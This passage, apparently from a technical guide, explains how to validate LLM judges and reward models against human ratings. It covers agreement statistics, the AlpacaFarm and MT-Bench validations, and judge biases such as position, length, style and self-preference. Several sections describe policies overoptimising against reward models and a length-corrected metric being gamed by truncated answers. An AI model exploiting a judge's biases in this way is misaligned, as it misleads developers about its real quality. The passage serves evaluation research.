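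The method depends on having suitable policies to combine. A weighted sum of the five related reward models explained 87% of the variation in the target's scores for the same prompt, while nine from other groups explained 55%. The method also predicts what a policy will be like after training on a given reward, but someone still has to find out whether people would prefer that policy.

A developer who only needs best-of-n sampling can reasonably pick a reward model by its accuracy on similar prompts. For reinforcement learning, accuracy is useful mainly for ruling out the weakest candidates. The developer can then score a few hundred of the policy's own responses with each remaining reward model, discard any whose scores barely differ between responses, and favor those that share the policy's base model and prompts. Finally, the developer can run a short training run against each of the two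 or three that remain and compare the resulting policies on a metric that doesn't rely on any of those reward models.

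## Checking the metric against human raters

After choosing a metric, a developer still has to check whether its scores agree with human ratings of the models being evaluated. Published validation figures are only a rough guide, because they come from other models, prompts and raters. The developer therefore needs to run a validation study, which can be quite small and takes one round of human ratings.

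### Designing the study

The systems in the study should resemble the ones that the metric will later be used to compare. A developer choosing between checkpoints of one recipe should include several such checkpoints, some of which differ only slightly. Ranking GPT-4 above an untuned base model is a much easier test. For the same reason, the prompts should come from the intended use.

At least three people then rate every item, which is either one response or a pair of responses to the same prompt. They work independently, see pairs in random order and don't know which system wrote which response. Comparing their ratings shows how often people agree with one another, and without that figure it is hard to tell whether 65% agreement between the metric and the raters is good or bad. The developer measures this agreement between raters first, then runs the metric on the same responses. Anyone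 who adjusts a judge's prompt to fit these ratings needs new ratings for the final check.

### Measures for single items

Item-level agreement is the share of comparisons in which the metric and a human prefer the same response. It can look high by chance. If a judge and a rater each pick the newer model on 80% of prompts, but at random, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

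κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of the two gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example, an observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of only 0.22. If both had split their verdicts evenly, the same 75% would give a kappa of 0.5.

On a five-point scale, plain kappa penalises a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more, usually by the square of the distance between the scores. For example, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), one of the LLM judges gave the same five-level score as a panel of experts on only 66.7% of 135 examples, but was at most one level off on 98.5%. Its weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 for pairs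 of experts. For finer scales, such as 0 to 100, researchers more often use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

### Measures for whole systems

Developers mostly want to know which model is better, so they also need system-level correlation. They average the metric's scores and the human scores for each system, then compare the two rankings. With k systems, and d the difference between a system's two ranks, Spearman's correlation (without ties) is

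ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [ k(k² − 1) ]

Kendall's correlation, τ, is computed from pairs of systems instead. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, τ = (C − D) / (C + D). Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so a τ of 0.8 means a pairwise accuracy of 90%. Pairwise accuracy is the easiest of these measures to act on because it estimates how often a developer who follows the metric will pick the model that people prefer.

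Agreement with human raters can differ a great deal between individual items and model averages. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and LLM ratings of 300 behavioural samples correlated at between 0.14 and 0.60, depending on the trait. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlations substantially, but agreement stayed poor for deference, the trait with the lowest item-level correlation. Conversely, a judge with a small but consistent bias can agree with raters on most items and still put two similar models in the wrong order.

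### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

AlpacaFarm is a useful case because its developers validated both their metric's judgments and the conclusions they drew from it. Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models: five from GPT-4, four from ChatGPT and four from Davinci003, an older model. The raters differed in their prompts and worked examples, and two were told to prefer long or short answers. For evaluation, the pool compared each model's responses with Davinci003's on the 805 instructions. For training, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the pool's preferences at random to imitate human raters' inconsistency.

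They then ran the main training methods twice, once using simulated preferences for training and simulated raters to judge the models, and once using human preferences and crowdworkers. If the simulation is a good substitute, the methods should rank in the same order both times. This is a more demanding test than comparing human and metric scores on the same outputs, because it covers the whole development process.

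At the item level, the evaluation pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. A fourth crowdworker agreed with such a majority 66% of the time, so the pool matched the majority about as often as another person would. Dubois and colleagues chose 16 crowdworkers from 34 applicants, and each of the 16 had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time. This was a reasonable way to catch careless work, but it also removed disagreement with one of the models under validation.

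AlpacaFarm reports a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.98 between its automatic metric and human ratings. Its results table gives both scores for ten systems. In the table, SFT means supervised fine-tuning, on either 10,000 or 52,000 examples. Expert iteration is a form of rejection sampling, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes a model on the preferred response in each pair.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
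|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The two rankings differ only in that ChatGPT and PPO swap ranks, as do the two SFT models. Each of these four systems is one rank off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/990, or 0.98. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of systems.

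| Systems compared | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.98 | 0.91 | 43 of 45 |
| The six trained systems, from PPO to Binary FeedME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 14 of 15 |
| The three weakest of those six | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 of 3 |

A correlation between three data points is weak evidence. If Binary FeedME had scored 0.2 points higher in simulation, the last Spearman figure would have been −0.50. But a developer comparing variants of a recipe usually has a handful of systems a few points apart, as in the last row. The 0.98 figure is high largely because it is easy to tell GPT-4 from LLaMA 7B, whose simulated win rates differ by almost 68 points.

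The simulated and human raters disagree about ChatGPT and PPO by much more than the one-rank swap suggests. The simulated raters put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead, while the crowdworkers put PPO 2.2 points ahead. Each human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the human result is compatible with a tie but not with a 14.6-point lead for ChatGPT.

The PPO row compares two different models, though, one trained on simulated preferences and the other on human ones. Dubois and colleagues also had people judge their best PPO model from the simulation, and it won only 43% of comparisons. It was well behind ChatGPT, as it was in simulation, but it was also no better than SFT 10k, the model its training started from, which won 44%. In simulation, PPO had appeared to improve on SFT 10k by 10.1 points. If the 43% belongs to the same checkpoint as the table's 46.8%, which seems likely, the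 metric showed a large improvement that human raters did not see at all, despite the 0.98 correlation between rankings.

Dubois and colleagues designed the simulation for choosing a method that a developer would then train on human preferences, so they don't present this as a failure. PPO did rank first among the trained methods both times. The simulation was less useful for choosing settings, since they used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for PPO on human preferences and 0.002 on simulated ones. A developer comparing hundreds of variants is often comparing settings like this one.

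### A closer match that hid overoptimisation

Some single GPT-4 prompts agreed with the human majority on individual items about as often as the whole pool did, and the best of them reached 68%, above the human agreement rate. A developer who judged metrics by agreement alone would have chosen that prompt instead of building a pool.

Dubois and colleagues tested the consequences by training separate reward models on preferences from people, the noisy pool and a single GPT-4 prompt, then optimising against each for longer and longer. With human preferences, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept increasing, a pattern called overoptimisation. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With the GPT-4 prompt as both the source of preferences and the judge, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. A developer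 relying on that prompt would have optimised for too long and picked the wrong method.

The explanation seems to be that GPT-4 answers consistently. The researchers measured this by counting how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. A reward model can learn a consistent rater's preferences quite accurately, which leaves few errors for the policy to exploit. It makes more errors on human preferences because they are noisier. When the researchers removed one component of the simulation at a time, the random flips mattered most, and neither the pool without flips nor the single prompt showed a downturn in best-of-n sampling. The 25% flip rate was the lowest they tried that produced a downturn, so they had partly fitted the simulation to reproduce it.

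A PPO model trained on the GPT-4 prompt's preferences won 50% of comparisons judged by human raters. A PPO model trained on the noisy pool's preferences won only 43%, even though the pool simulates human raters better than the GPT-4 prompt does.

### Easy pairs and missing pairs

In machine translation, *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) had already shown that including systems much better or worse than the rest often leads to falsely confident conclusions about how well a metric works. The same problem affects evaluations of LLM judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on responses from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. Agreement rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The overall figure therefore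 depends on the mix of pairs, and a developer can raise it by adding a bad model.

A study can deliberately include systems of widely different quality, as long as it reports each level separately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, used GPT-4 to compute win rates on summaries and checked it with a human study of three matchups. The researchers chose three systems with widely different win rates and compared each with the same PPO model. They sampled 150 comparisons for DPO, 100 for PPO at a higher sampling temperature (which makes outputs more random) and 125 for the supervised model. Two people judged each DPO and PPO comparison, so the researchers could measure agreement between humans, but only one person judged each comparison for the supervised model. Samples of this size can expose a badly wrong judge but not a modest bias, because with 125 judgements the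 standard error on a win rate near 50% is about 4.5 points.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger validation study on translation, *To Ship or Not to Ship*, with 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems at Microsoft. They usually compared two to four systems at a time on the same set of about 500 sentences, and bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100. They evaluated the metrics by pairwise accuracy rather than Pearson's correlation because a metric can use different ranges of scores for different languages.

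BLEU ranked 74.6% of 3,344 pairs of systems in the same order as the human raters did. COMET, a neural metric that learns from human ratings of translations, agreed with the raters on 83.4%. On the 1,717 pairs where the raters' scores differed significantly, agreement was 88.2% for BLEU and 96.5% for COMET. This implies agreement of only about 60% for BLEU and 70% for COMET on the remaining pairs. Some of those disagreements are not metric errors, because the human order was itself uncertain.

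Kocmi and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring small differences in the metric. When they counted only the pairs where COMET's difference was statistically significant, its accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1%. This left the other pairs undecided, though the raters had found a significant difference in 17.3% of them. For daily development this is usually a good tradeoff, since developers can take undecided comparisons to a larger test or to human raters.

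Microsoft had used BLEU to decide which improved models went on to human evaluation, and this probably inflated BLEU's agreement with the raters in Kocmi and colleagues' data. On 161 pairs of Microsoft's own successive models, BLEU agreed with the raters 99.4% of the time and COMET 98.1%. On 246 pairs that compared Microsoft's models with other companies' systems, where BLEU had played no part in the selection, BLEU agreed only 90.7% of the time and COMET 98.4%. Models that people would have preferred, but that had lower BLEU scores, may never have reached the raters. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence because they could not test the rejected models. A developer can avoid the problem by also sending the raters some models that the metric would have ruled out.

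### Human agreement as a ceiling

Because people disagree, no metric can match every rater, and researchers usually treat the rate at which humans agree with each other as the most they can expect from a metric. Zheng and colleagues applied this standard to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, using about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. With ties included, agreement was 66% and 63%, respectively.

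The version without ties is better known, but it covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes, and the agreement expected by chance is higher, at 50% instead of 33%. Adjusting for chance as kappa does gives 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. The figure with ties is more relevant to anyone planning to use GPT-4's verdicts on all prompts. Both comparisons still support the conclusion that GPT-4 was about as close to a typical rater as another rater was, on questions and models of that period.

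A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so human-human agreement is not a strict ceiling. Suppose one response in every pair is better, and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks the better response agrees with a single rater on 80%. The limit on a judge's agreement with single ratings is the rate at which individual raters match the best possible verdict.

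Agreement also depends on whether the judge is compared with one rater or with a majority. In the same example, the majority of three raters picks the better response 89.6% of the time, so a judge only as accurate as one rater would agree with that majority on about 74% of pairs. Comparing this with the 68% agreement between two people makes the judge look more accurate than a human rater. A fair comparison scores a held-out person against the majority of the others, as Dubois and colleagues did to get their 66%.

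*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to three published datasets, which cover code summaries, commit messages (descriptions of a change to code) and code readability, with three to nine ratings per item. Over each whole dataset, the judge that the original researchers had rated highest agreed with the pooled ratings less than a held-out human did. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

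On items where people disagreed most, some judges had appeared to beat the human raters. Part of this apparent advantage comes from selecting items by human disagreement, which lowers the human agreement score on those items, while the judge's ratings play no part in the selection. He and colleagues tested this by giving a held-out human the judge's role. On contested code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo in judging whether a summary covered the content. Contested items are also common. Nearly half of the commit messages had ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4, which the overall agreement figure did not reflect.

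### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures establishes how much agreement is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set aside one annotator, j. For each item, calculate how well the LLM's answer matches those of the remaining annotators. For categories, this is the share of them who gave the same answer. Do the same for annotator j.
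2. Find the share of items on which the LLM matches the others at least as well as j does, ρᶠ, and the share on which j matches them at least as well as the LLM does, ρʰ. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
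4. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and calculate ω, the share of annotators for whom the LLM passes. If ω is at least 0.5, the LLM may replace a human annotator.

The third step uses a paired t-test. For each item, d is 1 if the annotator matches the others better, −1 if the LLM does and 0 for a tie. With n items, mean d̄ and standard deviation s, the statistic is

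t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose that over 100 items the expert does better on 22, the LLM does better on 16, and they tie on 62. Then d̄ is 0.06 and s is about 0.62. With ε at 0.2, t is −2.3 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.01, so the LLM passes for this annotator before the correction for multiple tests. With ε at 0.1, t is −0.6 and it fails. The LLM can pass despite doing slightly worse than the expert because ε sets how much worse is acceptable. A developer should therefore fix ε before seeing the results.

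Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets, including ones on sentiment in restaurant reviews and features of skin lesions. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench and SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. On SummEval, two models passed once their prompts included four worked examples.

The MT-Bench result looks odd beside the 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported, but the judges were different, and the alternative annotator test counts ties as verdicts. The test also had only three experts and about two ratings per item on average, so the "remaining annotators" were often a single person. Calderon and colleagues point out that disagreement among annotators makes it hard for any LLM to pass, so a failure can mean that the ratings are too noisy to justify replacing anyone. If the annotators are very weak, an LLM may pass by beating people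 who should not have been the standard. Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting agreement between the annotators and, where it is low, using a smaller ε and more items.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to the many datasets that have a different set of raters for each item. It repeatedly samples items, draws several human ratings for each and replaces one with the LLM's. The LLM passes if agreement within these mixed panels is statistically no worse than within all-human ones. About 100 items were often sufficient. LLMs passed in about half of the real-world set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

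### Other raters, other judges

An automatic judge can agree with one group of human raters and hardly at all with another. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Scores from one judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', depending on the aspect of quality.

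The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent with one another, since a single crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other four. But they measured something different from the experts' ratings, and the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in expert ratings but only about 1% of the variation in crowdworker ratings, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the source article. They therefore could not have validated any metric's ranking of systems, and a check on rater consistency would not have caught this. Narayanan can't say whether expertise caused the difference, because the experts also had a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

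A judge's consistency is also a poor test of whether it agrees with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) asked two small judges to score 300 responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its correlation with average human scores was 0.28. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 92.3% and 0.34. Both judges and the GPT-2 model that wrote the responses are weak by current standards, so the low correlations are weak evidence about today's judges.

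In a more recent study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judges evaluate 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote, covering nine systems. They preregistered the common expectation that judges would disagree with people on single items but rank systems much as people do. Item-level agreement was low, as expected, with a median kappa of 0.22. This was partly because the researchers excluded tied human votes but allowed the judges to declare ties, so every tie they declared counted as a disagreement.

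The rankings varied more between judges than expected. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.89 for two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.67 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, which ordered only 21 of the 36 pairs of systems as Arena's users did. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the judges' size or price. Because τ here measures agreement with Arena's users, a lower value does not necessarily mean that a judge was wrong about quality.

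Collecting more verdicts helped only when the judge tended to prefer the same system as the human voters. Of the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably matched it on 22 with just 25 verdicts per pair, which was often fewer than the number of human votes needed. Luna failed to match it on 16 pairs even with the largest samples, which had up to 100 verdicts.

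Without human ratings, a developer might ask a second company's judge to confirm the first. Han and Kim found that this could filter out wrong conclusions. On the same 23 pairs, Luna alone reached a significant conclusion on 14 and was right about seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, but no conclusion for the other 15 pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree brought no improvement, because both were wrong about the same pair. The developer can't tell from agreement alone which of these situations applies.

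Some disagreement with human votes is unavoidable. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the team that runs Arena, which found that when twelve judges all agreed on a comparison, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have had unusual taste. One vote per item isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, which is a strong reason to collect several.

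### Picking the best of several responses

A good overall correlation can also hide a judge's weakness at choosing between answers to the same prompt, which is all that best-of-n sampling requires. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with reference scores supplied with the dataset. The correlation over all responses was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But choosing the response GPT-5 rated highest achieved only 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

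Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts receive good answers from every model and others receive poor ones, and a judge that recognises this will agree with the reference scores without being able to tell the four answers apart. Landesberg separated the two effects by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. If S is the judge's score for response i to prompt x, and S̄ₓ its average for that prompt, then

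S(x, i) = S̄ₓ + [ S(x, i) − S̄ₓ ]

Only score differences between responses to the same prompt can affect which response wins. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was just 0.27.

Ties made matters worse because the choice between tied responses was random. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. That test was easier because 500 of the pairs included one deliberately unhelpful response, and the benefit was less consistent with four responses to choose from.

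A modest within-prompt correlation may not matter to a developer comparing average scores over many prompts. But for best-of-n sampling, or for choosing preference pairs for DPO, the validation study needs human ratings of several responses to each prompt from the actual policy. The developer can then use the metric to choose one response per prompt and measure how much better people rate those responses than randomly chosen ones.

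## Systematic errors of language-model judges

Using more prompts reduces the noise from a judge's random disagreements with human raters, but it doesn't remove a systematic bias. Suppose two variants are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and the judge's preference for length raises that variant's expected win rate from 50% to 53%. With 805 prompts, the margin of error is 3.5 points, so a careful developer would call the result a tie more often than not. With 10,000 prompts, the margin is about 1 point, and the developer will almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the wordier variant is better.

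When a judge compares two variants, a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Training makes this less likely, because a policy trained against a reward model or a judge changes in whatever way raises its score. Random errors favour no particular kind of response, so the policy learns little from them, but it can easily learn to write more if the judge favours length. A developer therefore needs to know which features a judge rewards as well as how often it agrees with people.

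### Position

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured several biases in five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, on a scale where 0 means no bias. Position bias was at most 0.04, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

Position can matter much more when two answers are close in quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers of nearly equal quality in both orders. They designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge picked it both times. A judge that ignored the order should do so about half the time, and one that tossed a coin about a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 42%, but Llama 3.2 3B only 0.7%, so the order must have decided nearly all its verdicts. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were at about 11%. (The prompt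 demanded a single letter as the answer, which may not suit models of that kind.)

Judging each pair of responses in both orders stops position bias from favouring either variant, but a pair with conflicting verdicts provides no evidence about which response is better. If two-thirds of the pairs have conflicting verdicts, a test with 805 prompts has only about 270 informative ones. Developers comparing similar checkpoints should expect to lose more pairs this way than the published figures for position bias suggest.

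### Length

AlpacaEval shows how large a length bias can be. Its reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Any judge can be tested for this bias by scoring the same model under both instructions and comparing the results.

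Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt x:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γₓ )

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the reference model, and d is the difference in length between the two responses. Dividing d by its standard deviation s puts it on a common scale, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt, γₓ, which matters more for some models than for others. Dubois and colleagues estimated γₓ once from the whole leaderboard, then fitted the other three coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model would not change earlier scores.

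They then asked what the win rate would have been if both responses had been the same length. At equal length d is 0, the length term disappears, and the corrected win rate is the average over all prompts of

σ( θ + ψ · γₓ )

A policy could be exactly as good as the reference model, with θ at 0 and no effect of difficulty, but always give answers one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the judge prefers the policy 65% of the time, while the corrected win rate is 50%.

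On the real leaderboard, the length correction raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the wide range of models raises both correlations. The changes to individual scores are more informative. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling, gave answers nearly twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus. It led Opus by 34.9% to 29.0% before the correction and trailed it by 30.0% to 40.4% afterwards. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF or similar methods, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, optimised for length.

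The effect of asking for concise or detailed answers shrank a great deal for some models and hardly at all for others.

| Model | Uncorrected win rate, concise to detailed (%) | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
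| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

After the length correction, a one-line instruction could still raise Claude 2.1's score by 12 points, compared with 15 before, and could raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's by slightly more than before. Dubois and colleagues report that the average variation fell from 25% to 10%, but this is relative to each model's score, and the corrected scores are mostly higher. Some of the remaining effect may be real, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also describes a Llama 3 model whose corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

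A correction can also create a new way to game the metric. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where they were much better than the reference and about as long. The regression attributed the many losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Penalising large values of the length coefficient φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

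Not every judge favors long answers. Soumik found a clear preference for length in Llama and two Gemini models (0.24 to 0.44), almost none in GPT-4o, and a mild preference for concise answers in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). A fixed penalty on length would make Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts worse. Fitting a regression to each judge's own verdicts avoids this problem, but this still treats length as having no value in itself, which is wrong for a request such as "list every side effect".

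### Style and correctness

Besides length, a judge may respond to headings, bullet points or a confident tone. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) modified the judge's prompt in Arena-Hard to ask for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as an overall preference. Across models, and averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts, because each judge gave all the scores for an answer and may have rated its style highly after liking it for other reasons.

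Their second experiment is better evidence. They altered the best-scoring model's responses in one way at a time and measured how far its score fell. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96% and heavy compression by 63%. Changing one important fact in each response, for example from "always" to "never", lowered it by only 13%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the error only one. But a user who acts on a wrong answer is worse off than one who puts up with a rude tone.

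Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks that have answer keys, and tested three models on it before and after DPO. The table gives the change in points.

| Data for supervised fine-tuning | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
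| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have seen a large improvement each time and missed the loss of knowledge. The judge may not have been wrong, however, because DPO may have made the answers more pleasant or better organised, which people value but answer keys don't measure. In a comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of answer-keyed tests. The human votes correlated with the same tests at 0.68 and 0.65. The judge's scores therefore matched human preferences more closely than correctness, and whether that is an error depends on what the developer wants to measure.

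A developer can test for formatting bias by removing the headings and bullet points from a set of responses, without changing the words, and having the judge compare the two versions. Corrections to the judge's prompt help some judges more than others. The best of Soumik's nine corrections raised agreement with the benchmark labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were not statistically significant. No combination exceeded 71% agreement.

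Another remedy is to have the judge check one criterion per call. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled that a response recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the rule along with the rest of the set. This inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Separate calls avoid the problem but cost more, and the developer then has to decide how to weigh criteria such as correctness and writing quality against each other.

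### A judge's own answers and its relatives'

A strong model may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so a high win rate for itself proves nothing. Yang and colleagues tried to hold quality constant. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. Their measure is

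β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ is the share in which it picked the target both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured themselves by a statistically significant or near-significant margin, nine favoured other models, and three were close to neutral. The extremes were Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat at 0.307 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −0.229. Models that wrote better answers were no more neutral, so a developer can't avoid the bias by picking the strongest model as judge.

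The weak point is the definition of equal quality, because the two scoring models have tastes of their own. If they both undervalue a certain style, a model that writes in that style and likes it will seem biased towards itself. Three human experts agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases, which is reassuring but not conclusive. (The breakdown by type of task is best ignored. For one Qwen model it gives values from 0.34 to 0.54 on tasks that make up 86% of the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with an overall value of 0.124.)

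Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice as the verdict. This cut β by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. The cut for LongCat was 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

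A judge's preference for its own outputs can extend to those of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, found a positive bias in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. Many developers train on data written by a stronger model, so a policy can resemble a judge even if the two have different names. The safest judge comes from a model family that did not supply the policy, the reference model or the training data.

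Even unrelated judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several models whether the source article supported a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but the models matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. Two judges that were each right about 72% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only about 60% of items. Agreement of 89% implies that both were wrong on about 22% of items, or roughly four-fifths of each judge's errors. Some of these apparent errors are probably noise in the human labels, but a panel of such judges would still add little to a single judge. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to panel members whose outputs are highly correlated.

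### High scores for a constant response

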